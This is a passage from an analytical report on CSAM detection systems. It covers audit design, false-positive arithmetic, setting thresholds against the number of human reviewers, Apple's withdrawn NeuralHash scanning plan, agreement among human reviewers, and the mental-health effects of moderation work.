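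Before anyone sees the results of an audit on a real service, the auditors should decide how many images to test, how to draw them, and which threshold, model and hash list to use. Otherwise a company could keep repeating the test until it passed. A detector that averages 2.4 errors per million images has only a 5% chance of making none in a test of 1.25 million, but if the company can run the test ten times and publish the best result, the chance of an error-free result rises to 40%.

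A second reviewer should then label each sampled image without knowing its score or the first reviewer's label. The sample should include some unflagged images, so that neither reviewer can assume that the detector flagged the image they are looking at. If both know that it did, they may make the same mistake.

The auditors should report results for hash matching and classifiers separately. Suppose a company gets 1,000 flags from hash matching, 99.5% of them right, and 100 from a classifier, 41% of them right. The combined precision is 94%, which hides that most of the classifier's flags are wrong.

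Results for different groups of users matter for the same reason, but they need much larger samples. If 1% of uploads come from a particular group, a test that finds no false positives in 1.25 million images includes only 12,500 of theirs. The false positive rate for that group could still be 240 per million, a hundred times the target. The auditors would need to sample extra images from small groups or admit that they know little about them. Companies don't always publish even the breakdowns that the law requires. EU rules require the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official language, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only four of the eight platforms they studied broke it down by language.

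A result applies only to the version the auditors tested, so the company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the hash list. It can save work by running the old and new versions on the same uploads and having people check only the images on which the versions disagree. If both versions flag the same 9,000 images and each flags 1,000 that the other does not, reviewers need to open only those 2,000 to find out which version is more precise. The company would still have to run a seeded test to find out what both versions miss.

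Outsiders can verify some of the figures that companies publish. Grimm compared the number of CyberTipline reports that seven companies said they had sent with the number NCMEC said it had received, and treated differences of less than about 1% as ordinary counting errors. In a second audit, he checked whether the data files that Meta and TikTok published for successive periods gave the same figures for earlier periods. Together, the two audits found serious problems in three companies' data. No outside organisation keeps a second count of the flags that a company's reviewers reject, so outsiders can't verify an error ratio this way unless the company gives auditors access.

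## Setting the threshold to fit the reviewers available

Once a company has measured a detector's recall and false positive rate at several thresholds, it can work out how many reviewers each threshold needs. If it screens N images a day, the right and wrong flags add up to:

flags a day = N(rp + f(1 − p))

The company compares this total with its capacity, which is the number of reviewers on shift multiplied by the number of flags each can review. We assume that one person can review 500 flags in a shift, or about one a minute. The true figure depends on the material, since a video takes longer than a photograph, and on how much of this work people can do accurately and without harm.

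On the example service, the detector with 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate raises 10,024 flags a day, slightly more than the 10,000 that twenty reviewers can open.

### How a backlog grows

With 20 reviewers, the backlog grows by 24 flags a day, so it takes more than a year to add up to one day's work. The bigger problem is that the reviewers have no spare time, so they never catch up after a busy day. With 15 reviewers, the backlog grows by 2,524 flags a day. After a month, about 76,000 flags are waiting, and a new flag at the back of the queue will wait ten days.

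Suppose the number of flags doubles for one day. Twenty-two reviewers can check 11,000 flags a day, so they finish that day with 9,048 unopened. After that, they can check 976 old flags a day on top of the new ones, so clearing the backlog takes about nine days.

| Reviewers on shift | Spare capacity on a normal day | Days to clear one day of doubled flags |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | Never |
| 21 | 476 | 20 |
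| 22 | 976 | 9 |
| 25 | 2,476 | 3 |
| 30 | 4,976 | 1 |

Flags might double because a mislabelled picture goes viral, or because families upload their beach photographs in the first week of the school holidays. Software can group copies of a viral picture so that one decision covers them all, but reviewers have to judge each beach photograph separately. Keeping 22 people on shift every day takes about 31 employees if each works five days a week, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

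A company that can't hire more people can start from its capacity, C, and work out the highest false positive rate it can afford:

f = (C/N − rp) / (1 − p)

Because CSAM is so rare, the highest false positive rate the reviewers can handle is almost exactly C/N, the number of flags they can open divided by the number of images scanned. The three reviewers on the example service can open 1,500 flags a day, so the false positive rate can't exceed about 0.015%, and it should be lower to leave room for busy days.

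Some mismatches between flags and reviewers are far too large for hiring to fix. One company in Grossman and colleagues' interviews collected eight months of review work in 90 minutes, so flags were arriving nearly 4,000 times as fast as the team could review them.

### The price of each extra image

Suppose the example service ran its detector at a stricter threshold, with 60% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01%. Each day it would find 18 CSAM images instead of 24, but raise only about 1,000 wrong flags, which three reviewers could handle. The next table adds two more invented settings. Its last column gives the extra reviews needed to find each extra CSAM image, compared with the row above.

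| Recall | False positive rate | CSAM found a day | Wrong flags a day | Fewest reviewers | Reviews per extra image found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.001% | 12 | 100 | 1 | 9 |
| 60% | 0.01% | 18 | 1,000 | 3 | 151 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 24 | 10,000 | 21 | 1,501 |
| 90% | 1% | 27 | 100,000 | 201 | 30,001 |

At 80% recall, reviewers open about 418 images on average for each CSAM image they find, but each of the last six takes about 1,500 reviews, or three full shifts. This is because a good classifier ranks the likeliest images first, so each step down the ranking reaches images that are less likely to be CSAM.

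Is an extra image worth three shifts? A cost-weighted threshold makes the company answer that question openly. Let M be the harm of missing one CSAM image and W the harm of one wrong flag. The total harm in a day is:

missed images × M + wrong flags × W

At 60% recall this comes to 12M + 1,000W, and at 80% it is 6M + 10,000W. The two are equal when M is 1,500 times W. If the company thinks missing an image is worse than 1,500 wrong flags, it should choose 80% recall, and otherwise 60%. By the same arithmetic, moving to 90% recall makes sense only if one miss is worse than 30,000 wrong flags.

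The rule also works for single images. If q is the probability that an image is CSAM, the expected harm is qM if the software leaves it alone and (1 − q)W if the software flags it. The software should therefore flag the image when the odds, q / (1 − q), are higher than W/M. If a company considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a wrong flag, its software should flag images with odds above 1 to 1,000. For a classifier calibrated on a test set of half CSAM and half innocent images, used where the prevalence is 3 per million, that threshold is a score of about 0.997.

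Nobody can measure M and W exactly. W includes a minute of a reviewer's time, a stranger's look at a private photograph, and a small chance that the reviewer wrongly confirms it as abuse material. M varies greatly between images. Missing another copy of a picture police identified years ago does harm, but missing the only picture of a child who is being abused now could be far worse. A company may therefore want to set M higher for new material than for known material.

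A company that picks any threshold is weighing misses against wrong flags, even if nobody there has calculated the ratio. One that chooses 80% recall over 60% in the table is acting as if a miss were at least 1,500 times as bad as a wrong flag. Some people will object to putting a number on the harm of missing an abuse image at all, but writing the ratio down lets the people who run the review team, and outsiders, dispute it.

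### Hash matching first, a classifier second, people third

All five companies that reported to the European Commission for 2023 and 2024 said they combine several detection methods to improve accuracy. The most efficient order is to start with hash matching, which is fast and rarely wrong, and run the classifier only on images without a match. People then check what the software flagged.

Suppose 20 of the example service's 30 daily CSAM images are known, and hash matching finds 19 of them with practically no wrong flags. That leaves 11 for the classifier. At the stricter setting, it would find 6.6 of these on an average day, for a total of 25.6. The same three reviewers would have found only 18 with the classifier alone.

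Once hash matching has found most of the CSAM, loosening the classifier to raise recall from 60% to 80% finds only 2.2 more images a day but still adds 9,000 wrong flags, so each extra image takes about 4,100 reviews instead of about 1,500. However, nearly all the extra images would be new material, for which the company may have set a higher M. These figures assume that the classifier does as well on the 11 remaining images as on CSAM in general, which the company would have to test.

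Companies can also vary how they respond to a flag. Scheffler and Mayer suggest that a less certain method of detection, such as machine learning instead of matching, may call for a weaker response. A service might block a hash match at once, but leave a photograph with a middling classifier score in place until a person has looked at it. If the service hid every flagged photograph until review, it would hide about 10,000 innocent ones a day at the looser setting, and a nine-day backlog would keep some of them hidden for over a week.

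#### Which flag to open first

The order of the queue matters most when reviewers can't open everything. Suppose the example service raises 10,024 flags a day and has three reviewers, who can open 15% of the flags. If they take flags in order of arrival, they will find 3 or 4 of the 24 CSAM images. If they start with the highest scores, they will find at least 18, because their first 1,018 reviews cover everything the stricter threshold would have flagged.

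If reviewers open flags in order of score, highest first, the number they can get through sets the threshold. They get further down the list on quiet days than on busy ones. With 20 reviewers, the 24 flags left over each day would be the lowest-scoring ones and almost certainly innocent. The company still has to decide what to do with the flags nobody opens. If it keeps them forever, it accumulates private photographs marked as possible abuse material.

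The classifier's score alone is a poor guide to urgency. A company could rank flagged images by multiplying the probability that each is CSAM by a weight for its severity and for signs that a child is in danger now. Suppose one image has a 20% chance of being CSAM and no other warning signs, while another has a 5% chance but comes from an account that shows signs of grooming. If the company gives current danger ten times the weight, the images get priority scores of 0.2 and 0.5, and reviewers open the second one first.

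One such sign, according to Levy and Robinson, is a new account that contacts many users who appear to be children and is rejected by most of them. They add that this could equally be spam. The sign is therefore useful for ordering the review queue, where a mistake wastes a minute of a reviewer's time, but it is not safe grounds for a police report.

Reviewers shouldn't always leave known material until last. Google's report of a single known file, for example, led police to three abused children. Reserving part of each shift for hash matches would prevent many classifier flags arriving at once from delaying them.

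### Why a second detector removes fewer errors than expected

A company with too many flags might require two detectors to agree before it sends an image to a reviewer. If each detector wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent images, multiplying the rates gives a combined rate of one in a million, or ten wrong flags a day on the example service instead of 10,000.

That calculation is right only if the second detector is no more likely to flag an innocent image that the first flagged than any other innocent image. If it instead flags 20% of the innocent images that the first flagged, the service would have 2,000 wrong flags a day, 200 times as many as multiplication predicts.

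Two detectors can share errors even if they have no direct connection. If both make all their mistakes on portraits, and portraits are a tenth of uploads, each detector wrongly flags 1% of portraits. Even if their errors on portraits are unrelated, both will wrongly flag 1 portrait in 10,000, which makes 100 wrong flags a day instead of ten.

Perceptual hashes may well share a weakness of this kind. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that NeuralHash, which is a neural network, and PhotoDNA, which uses fixed image-processing steps, both wrongly matched different faces, and that neither wrongly matched any photographs without people. The results don't establish that the same pairs of faces produced false matches in both, but they do suggest that independently designed hashes won't necessarily make independent errors.

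Requiring both detectors to agree also lowers recall. If each finds 80% of CSAM and their misses are independent, they will both flag only 64%, or about 19 of the 30 images a day. If they tend to miss the same images, the loss is smaller. To find out what a second detector adds, a company can run it on the first detector's confirmed and rejected flags and count how many of each it also flags.

### Counting matches on an account

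Requiring several matches from one account, as Apple planned to do, is another way to cut wrong flags. Take a library of 100,000 innocent photographs and a false match rate of one in a million. The expected number of false matches, λ, is 0.1. If the errors are independent, the chance of exactly k false matches follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

Adding up the chances for every number at or above a threshold gives the risk to one innocent account:

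| Matches required | Chance of wrongly flagging the account | Accounts wrongly flagged per million of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 3 | 0.015% | 155 |
| 8 | about 1 in 4 trillion | practically none |

So eight matches would already meet Apple's target of less than one wrongly flagged account in a trillion. Apple chose 30 because it did the calculation for a library larger than any iCloud user had. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, a post on the computer security expert Eric Rescorla's blog, calls this a fairly reasonable procedure for accidental matches, and notes that one could work out the library size Apple assumed from the threshold. Under the Poisson formula, a threshold of 30 corresponds to nearly 6 million photographs.

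Much of the caution came from assuming an error rate of 1 in a million, when the measured rate was 3 in 100 million. Apple described this margin as two orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 33. At the measured rate, nine matches would have been enough even for the library of 6 million photographs.

*Revisiting First Impressions*, an analysis by the privacy research group Open Privacy, objects that the 100 million photographs Apple used to measure the false-match rate were a small sample for a service of its size, and that nobody outside Apple knew what they contained. Apple also tested about 500,000 pornographic images of adults and found no false matches. By the rule of three, the rate on such images could still have been as high as 6 per million, six times the worst case Apple assumed. Even at that rate, a person with 100,000 such images would expect fewer than one false match,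 so this alone would not have broken the system.

#### When one false match brings others with it

Similar photographs are a more serious problem for the calculation. Suppose the 100,000 photographs come in bursts of ten nearly identical shots, and if one shot in a burst matches the list, all ten do. The library then contains 10,000 independent bursts, and three matching bursts are enough to reach 30 matches. The chance of that is about 1 in 6 million. With bursts of 30, one matching burst would be enough, and the chance would be about 1 in 300.

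Real bursts are rarely so uniform, and small differences between shots may break some of the matches. But a parent may keep thousands of photographs of one child's face, and NeuralHash confused faces in Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's tests. They accept that requiring many matches can greatly reduce wrong flags, but the size of the reduction depends on how alike one person's photographs are. Apple published no test on whole libraries.

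Exact duplicates cause a simpler version of the problem. According to Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)*, a photograph saved twice under different identifiers would count twice towards Apple's threshold, and Apple's protocol relied on other software to prevent this. A company that can see its matches has an easier remedy, which is to count how many different list entries an account has matched. Thirty shots of one face that all match a single entry would then count once.

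### Apple's design and why the company dropped it

The cryptography in Apple's system was meant to enforce the threshold, so that users wouldn't have to trust the company's staff to respect it:

1. The phone computed a NeuralHash for each photograph on its way to iCloud and compared it with an encrypted hash list. The phone could not tell whether the photograph matched.
2. It uploaded the photograph with a "safety voucher", an encrypted record of the result and a reduced copy of the image.
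3. Apple's servers could open the vouchers for matching photographs only once the account had passed the threshold. Vouchers for all other photographs stayed closed.
4. A second, different perceptual hash checked the reduced copies.
5. Reviewers at Apple looked at the copies that passed. If they confirmed CSAM, they would disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

Phones would also have uploaded some dummy vouchers to stop Apple from counting the matches on accounts below the threshold. This would have protected innocent users, but it would have kept Apple from learning how many accounts held five or ten known images, or how often ordinary photographs matched in practice. Apple said it might lower the threshold after further tests of NeuralHash, but it would have had to run those tests on other photographs.

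An innocent person whose account passed 30 matches would probably not have been reported, since the reviewers would have seen ordinary photographs. But having strangers look at 30 or more of their pictures would have harmed that person's privacy.

#### Whom a threshold of 30 misses

A threshold of 30 does not flag people with small collections. The effective limit is a little above 30, because the hash will miss some altered copies. If it matches 90% of known images, someone with exactly 30 of them has a 4% chance of reaching the threshold. The chance is 58% with 33 images and over 99% with 40.

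Google's EU figures for 2024, 1,824 CSAM items and 503 reported accounts, give some idea of how many accounts such a rule might exclude. If each account had at least one item, no more than 45 of them (9%) could have had 30 or more. The comparison is imperfect because those figures come from services people use to send material to each other, and a photo library may hold far more. But the account in Google's single-file case would have stayed below Apple's threshold, judging by that file alone.

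A company that doesn't encrypt its users' photographs could use two cut-offs instead of one, sending accounts with one match to a reviewer and acting automatically only on those with many.

#### From announcement to withdrawal

Apple announced the system in August 2021 and paused it the next month. The EFF, a digital rights group that had delivered a petition against the system with more than 60,000 signatures, reported in December 2022 that Apple had officially dropped it. According to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023), Apple gave a fuller explanation only in 2023, when a child safety group complained.

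Pitz reprinted that explanation in *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*. It was a letter from Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, who wrote that Apple had found the system "not practically possible" to build without endangering users' security and privacy. He warned that scanning for one kind of content could lead to demands to scan for others, and that stored data would be exposed to new kinds of theft. He also mentioned parents on other platforms who had got into trouble over innocent pictures of their babies. The letter doesn't discuss the 30-match threshold or withdraw the one-in-a-trillion figure, so a mistake in that calculation was not Apple's stated reason for giving up the plan.

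The decision has since led to lawsuits accusing Apple of failing to limit the spread of CSAM on iCloud. In July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed one of them, a proposed class action by two people. *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the judge said no existing law requires companies to look for such material proactively and that any change was up to lawmakers. *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* (Douglas, 2026) reported the same month that a similar case by West Virginia was continuing in a state court.

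### What companies publish about their workload

Apple is unusual in having published both its threshold of 30 and the reasoning behind it. The European Commission's account of how five companies limited errors in 2023 and 2024 does not include the companies' thresholds or how many reviewers they had.

Staffing figures tend to cover every kind of content. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021) cites an estimate that Facebook had 15,000 human moderators and notes that critics wanted twice as many. The estimate doesn't show how many of the moderators reviewed suspected CSAM.

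Published counts of flags allow a rough estimate of reviewers' workload. At 500 reviews a shift, one person would have needed four days to check all 1,834 of Google's hash-matching flags from the EU in 2024. This fits Levy and Robinson's view that hash matching leaves reviewers a manageable amount of work. Snap's 189,057 flagged items from the EU in 2025 would have kept one person busy every day of the year. The 3.8 million files that Thorn's classifiers labelled as suspected new CSAM in 2025 would have taken about 21 people a day, spread across all of Thorn's customers.

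Regulators can ask for better figures. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, already sends periodic reporting notices to Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and WhatsApp. If companies had to report how many flags they raise a day, how many of those their reviewers open and how long the oldest has been waiting, outsiders could see whether a threshold suits the number of reviewers available.

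## Reviewing flagged images accurately and limiting harm to reviewers

A human reviewer acts as a second detector, with their own recall and false positive rate. Suppose each reviewer on the example service confirms 95% of the CSAM images they open and wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent ones. The software's 10,024 daily flags contain 24 CSAM images and 10,000 innocent ones, so the reviewers confirm about 23 CSAM images and 100 innocent ones. If the company reported everything they confirmed, only about 19% of its reports would be correct.

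Now suppose a second person checks each confirmed image, with the same error rates and independently of the first:

| Reviewers who must confirm | CSAM confirmed a day | Innocent images confirmed a day | Share of confirmations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.8 | 100 | 19% |
| 2 | 21.7 | 1 | 96% |
| 3 | 20.6 | 0.01 | 99.95% |

The second review takes only about a quarter of one person's shift, because it covers just the 123 images that the first reviewers confirmed. It lowers recall, since each extra review loses another 5% of the remaining CSAM. It also can't recover the CSAM that first reviewers wrongly dismiss, which is about one image a day. Finding that image would require reopening 9,901 dismissed images.

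A stricter threshold also makes reviewers' confirmations more likely to be correct. At the setting with 60% recall and 1,000 wrong flags a day, reviewers who checked each flagged image once would correctly confirm about 17 images a day as CSAM and wrongly confirm about 10 innocent ones, so 63% of confirmations would be correct.

### Why two reviewers make the same mistakes

The 96% figure holds only if reviewers make independent mistakes, but they can share errors just as two detectors can. For example, an adult who looks 15 to one reviewer will probably look 15 to the next.

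Suppose 200 of the 10,000 innocent images are hard cases. Each reviewer wrongly confirms half of the hard cases and gets the other 9,800 images right. The error rate is still 1% per reviewer, but now 50 innocent images are still wrongly confirmed after a second review and 25 after a third. Only 30% of confirmations are correct after two reviews, and 45% after three. Real reviewers' errors probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

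Trained people disagree fairly often about whether an image shows a child and whether it is indecent. Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues (2019), in *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual abuse material*, compared the judgments of a researcher and four employees of a UK police force. Each pair of people judged between 1,212 and 2,233 of the same images and agreed on 87% to 95% of them.

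Much of the disagreement between reviewers is about age. In a small exercise, five forensic analysts at a UK force estimated the ages of children in 99 images from closed cases. The highest and lowest estimates for the same child typically differed by four or five years. A difference that large can decide whether a reviewer treats a 16-year-old as a child, though it hardly matters for a toddler. The analysts agreed almost perfectly on the severity of the abuse in each image.

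### Are three reviewers better than two?

Many organisations that keep hash lists use triple verification, meaning that three trained people must classify an image as CSAM before its hash goes on the list. In *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026) tested this with the Dutch National Police. Two expert reviewers classified 2,031 images and videos that a colleague had already classified. They classified about half of the items without seeing anyone else's decision, and could look up earlier decisions for the rest.

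| | Blind | Earlier decisions visible |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 89.4% | 97.1% |
| Cohen's kappa, all items | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa, images | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa, videos | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who both put most items in the same category will often agree by chance. In the blind test, chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement, so kappa is (0.894 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.67.

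Seeing the earlier decisions may have helped reviewers notice something they had overlooked, or they may simply have followed their colleagues. One reviewer admitted looking at the others' answers in doubtful cases. One of the two reviewers also agreed slightly more often when voting third than when voting second (98.0% against 96.2%), which also suggests that reviewers followed their colleagues. Some of the gap may also come from the different items used in the two halves of the test.

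High agreement doesn't prove the reviewers were right. If each item had one correct answer and the two reviewers made independent mistakes, 89.4% agreement would mean each was wrong about 5.6% of the time. Mistakes they shared would count as agreement, so their real error rates could be higher.

When earlier decisions were visible, all three reviewers agreed on 91.6% of files, and at least one dissented on the other 8.4%. The 8.4% measures disagreement, although Rottier and colleagues discuss it as a false positive rate. A dissent could mean that the others had included an innocent image, that they had missed an illegal one, or that the law gave no clear answer. A police expert had picked the items to cover a range of ages and severity, so the disagreement rate on ordinary material could be quite different.

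Organisations that run hash lists differ on how many times an image should be reviewed. Of the five whose procedures Rottier and colleagues describe, two require three reviews and one varies the number with the difficulty of the image. Another went from three reviews to two after finding in an internal evaluation that the third added little. The fifth sets criteria for what belongs on the list and leaves the checking to its members. Rottier and colleagues also interviewed 14 experts, of whom seven favoured two reviews and seven favoured three.

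#### What experts disagree about

After the test, the two police reviewers went through 49 disputed items and explained their decisions. Most often, they said they had disagreed because one of them had recognised an image as part of a known series. Under Dutch law, an image that looks harmless by itself can count as CSAM if it belongs to a series with at least one explicit image. They also disagreed about age, about whether a pose was sexual, and about whether a caption could make a neutral picture illegal.

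Reviewers at a company may be much less familiar with known series of abuse images than police are. Two of them could easily both dismiss an image that a detective would recognise at once, and a third would probably dismiss it too. Adding reviewers with the same training doesn't correct this kind of error, but software that groups related images might.

The Dutch reviewers tended to choose "Other" when they were unsure of someone's age, because they would have to defend a CSAM classification in court. This protects innocent people but misses some older victims. Equally skilled reviewers at a company could do the opposite if they fear missing a child more than making a mistaken report, so the company's written rules should specify what to do when in doubt.

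### Searching for something that is almost never there

Reviewers may catch less than the assumed 95% of CSAM when they see so little of it. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did, because people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner.

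CSAM is even rarer among the example service's flags, at about 1 in 418. If reviewers missed 30% of it instead of 5%, they would confirm 17 of the 24 CSAM images flagged each day, and the combined recall of software and reviewers would fall from 76% to 56%. The effect may well be smaller for photographs that fill the screen, since many abuse images are unmistakable. It is more worrying for long videos, small details and reviewers working very fast. One of the Dutch police reviewers had reviewed 120,000 images the day before, or about four a second over an eight-hour day, and had "probably missed something".

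Airports deal with the problem by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the stream. A company that did the same with confirmed CSAM would have to add about 55 images to each reviewer's shift to bring the share up to 10%. Each reviewer would then see more than fifty abuse images a day instead of about one, which is hard to justify. It is better to remove innocent images from the queue with the second model described earlier, which would raise the share of CSAM to 4.4% without showing anyone an extra abuse image.

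A company can measure how often reviewers wrongly confirm innocent images, with much less harm to reviewers, by adding images that several people have already cleared to the review queue. A reviewer who wrongly confirms 1% of innocent images would make about ten mistakes on a thousand of these test images.

In double review, second reviewers with their own queue know that somebody has already confirmed every image in it, and they may follow that decision. If the company mixes those images with fresh flags, second reviewers don't know which ones have been confirmed, but they have to search for something rare, as first reviewers do. Sorting the flags with software first makes mixing the queues more practical.

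### How often the work makes people ill

Some reviewers suffer from intrusive memories, in which images from the material come back to them against their will. Psychologists use the term secondary traumatic stress for trauma symptoms, such as intrusive memories, avoidance and constant alertness, that develop from exposure to what happened to another person. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a medical diagnosis with stricter criteria. Under the American psychiatric manual, repeated exposure through pictures or video can count as a cause of PTSD only if it is part of the person's work.

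Most published rates come from self-report questionnaires. A high score means that someone may have a disorder, but a clinician has to confirm it. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) used both questionnaires and clinical assessments with 19 content moderators in the Seattle area and 26 people there who labelled data or gave technical support. Seventeen of the moderators dealt with physical or sexual abuse of children, among other material.

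| | Moderators (19) | Comparison group (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 5 (26%) | 4 (15%) |
| Current PTSD, by clinical interview | 1 (5%) | 0 |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 8 (42%) | 8 (31%) |
| Current mood disorder, by clinical interview | 3 (16%) | 0 |
| Major depression in the past, by clinical interview | 11 (58%) | 7 (27%) |

The questionnaire identified five moderators with probable PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed only one. One case out of 19 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 26%. The interviews suggest that the moderators were worse off than the comparison group, particularly in their mood. But nobody had examined the moderators before they took the job, so some of the depression may have begun earlier. Microsoft paid for the research and, according to the paper, had no role in its design or analysis.

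Gauthier and colleagues also surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Again, 26% scored above the threshold for probable PTSD, and 48% above the threshold for depression. The moderators reported an average of 13 work-related intrusive memories in two weeks. Nobody interviewed them, so if questionnaires overstate PTSD as much as they seemed to in Seattle, far fewer than 26% would have the disorder.

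*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports a survey completed by 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company. That response rate makes it less likely that mainly unhappy people answered. About 24% had moderate to severe distress, and 34% had scores that suggest depression. Only a third of the respondents encountered CSAM, so the results describe moderation in general. Half of the 89 people who had moved from customer support thought their wellbeing had improved.

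#### Police investigators and hotline analysts

There is more research on police officers, who see far more CSAM than most moderators. *Wellbeing Among Police Personnel Investigating Online Child Sexual Abuse* (Lundmark, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies. In most of the groups surveyed, roughly 20% to 30% reported high levels of symptoms such as secondary traumatic stress, and most staff were not severely affected. In one Australian interview study, 30 of 32 investigators said the work had no substantial negative effect on them. Other investigators described flashbacks, disturbed sleep, distrust of strangers and extreme protectiveness towards their own children.

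It's unclear how much of this comes from the images. *Crime scene examiners' mental health*, another review, puts PTSD among police in general at 14% to 19%. Some of the studies that Lundmark and colleagues compared found that online abuse investigators do worse than people in similar professions, while others found no real difference from other police.

Evidence on hotline analysts is more limited and comes from interviews. Ten of the 14 experts Rottier and colleagues interviewed worked at hotlines, and all 14 stressed the psychological strain of repeated exposure. One hotline had dropped the third review partly because of this strain. The interviews didn't measure symptoms, so they can't show how many analysts become ill.

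Some moderators develop PTSD. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of one who was treated at a hospital in Barcelona.

#### Does seeing more make it worse?

Studies conflict on whether people who see more abuse material have more symptoms. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who saw distressing content every day had more distress and secondary trauma than people who saw it less often. Gauthier and colleagues found no reliable link between symptoms and hours of exposure a day. Most of their moderators spent between two and four hours a day on such content, so their exposure may have varied too little to show an effect.

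In *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material*, Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 500 American investigators and forensic examiners whose exposure varied much more. About 17% viewed at least 10,000 still images in a typical month. The length and frequency of exposure had no clear relation to symptoms, although people who often saw violent material had slightly more symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

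That doesn't show the amount of exposure is harmless, because all these surveys cover people who were still in the job. Those most affected by the material may have left or moved to other duties, which could make the group with high exposure look healthier than it would if nobody had left.

### Lawsuits and outsourced reviewers

Court cases have made moderators' injuries widely known, but they are poor evidence of how common such injuries are. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a suit on behalf of more than 11,000 current and former moderators in the US. Each could receive at least $1,000, and more with a diagnosis of PTSD or a related condition. Lawyers in the case estimated that up to half might qualify for the extra money, but no court decided how many people the work had made ill.

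In Kenya, 185 former Facebook moderators sued Meta and the contractors it had used to hire moderators. Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital, examined those who volunteered and diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 of them, according to reports filed with the court in December 2024. A doctor's diagnosis is stronger evidence than a questionnaire, but these moderators were seeking compensation and there was no comparison group, so the proportion can't be applied to moderators elsewhere. They had also lost their jobs, which could have made their symptoms worse. In a case that Spence and DeMarco mention, a Spanish court did rule that one moderator's mental illness was due to work.

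Many content reviewers work for contractors, often far from the company whose users uploaded the material. Gauthier and colleagues studied two groups of moderators with very different working conditions. In the international group, 79% earned $30,000 a year or less and about half worked in a team. In the Seattle group, 58% earned at least $90,000 and nearly all worked in a team. The two groups had almost identical rates of probable PTSD, but this is weak evidence about whether pay and support make a difference, because the groups also differed in age, culture and recruitment, and the Seattle moderators spent more hours a day on distressing material.

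Secrecy may matter more. In the international group, moderators who had talked about their work with fewer people had more symptoms of PTSD and depression. At the company that Spence and DeMarco surveyed, those who worried that its wellbeing service wasn't confidential were considerably more distressed. Distress may also make people withdrawn or suspicious, which could partly explain these links. Still, a contractor can easily let reviewers talk about how the job affects them, as long as they don't disclose users' data, and can keep counselling records from managers.

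### Which protective measures work?

Lundmark and colleagues found many recommendations for protecting police, but no study that tested whether a measure worked. Most experiments have had volunteers or ordinary moderators look at legal material.

#### Blurring, greyscale and sound

*But Who Protects the Moderators?* (2018) proposed showing moderators a blurred image and letting them reveal only as much as they needed. According to *HateBuffer* (2025), a paper about filtering text for moderators, later tests found that blurring and greyscale improved people's mood without making their decisions less accurate, and that letting people uncover parts of the image reduced distress further.

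In a later experiment, though, altering disturbing images didn't appear to protect the people viewing them. Researchers randomly assigned 309 mock moderators to see the images blurred, in greyscale or unaltered, and measured their anxiety, mood and intrusive memories.

Stronger filters hide more of what a reviewer needs to see. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), a filter that made photographs look like paintings reduced negative feelings by 38% on average, but only 81% of the 107 viewers could describe the content. Some found the result more disturbing, like unpleasant art. Blurring part of the image reduced negative feelings by 26%, and 96% could interpret it.

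Describing a picture is also much easier than judging whether someone in it is 17. The Dutch police reviewers used skin and teeth to estimate age, and blurring removes those details, while greyscale keeps more of them. It would be sensible to show reviewers every flagged image small and in greyscale first, which is enough to dismiss a beach photograph, and let them restore the full image when age or context is in doubt. Nobody seems to have tested how this affects accuracy on CSAM.

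Few investigators choose such filters for themselves. Only 2 of the 500 respondents in Mitchell and colleagues' survey often changed images to black and white. Respondents who often shrank images had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, perhaps because people who are already struggling are more likely to shrink them.

Turning the sound down or off was far more popular, and 53% did it often. Those who did reported slightly higher wellbeing, but no fewer symptoms. Investigators in several studies have said that video with sound upsets them more than pictures do, so muting by default seems reasonable. But speech can reveal a child's age, a language or a threat, and a reviewer who never listens may miss it, so the effect on accuracy needs testing too.

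#### Time limits, rotation and counselling

Employers commonly limit the hours people spend on distressing material, but the results on exposure conflict and give no clear basis for any particular limit. Only 21 of the 500 American investigators worked at agencies that offered rotation or time limits. They were no healthier than the rest, but 21 people are too few to rule out a benefit. Those who took breaks while viewing had slightly fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Breaks and shorter shifts could also make reviewers more accurate by reducing fatigue, although none of these surveys measured that.

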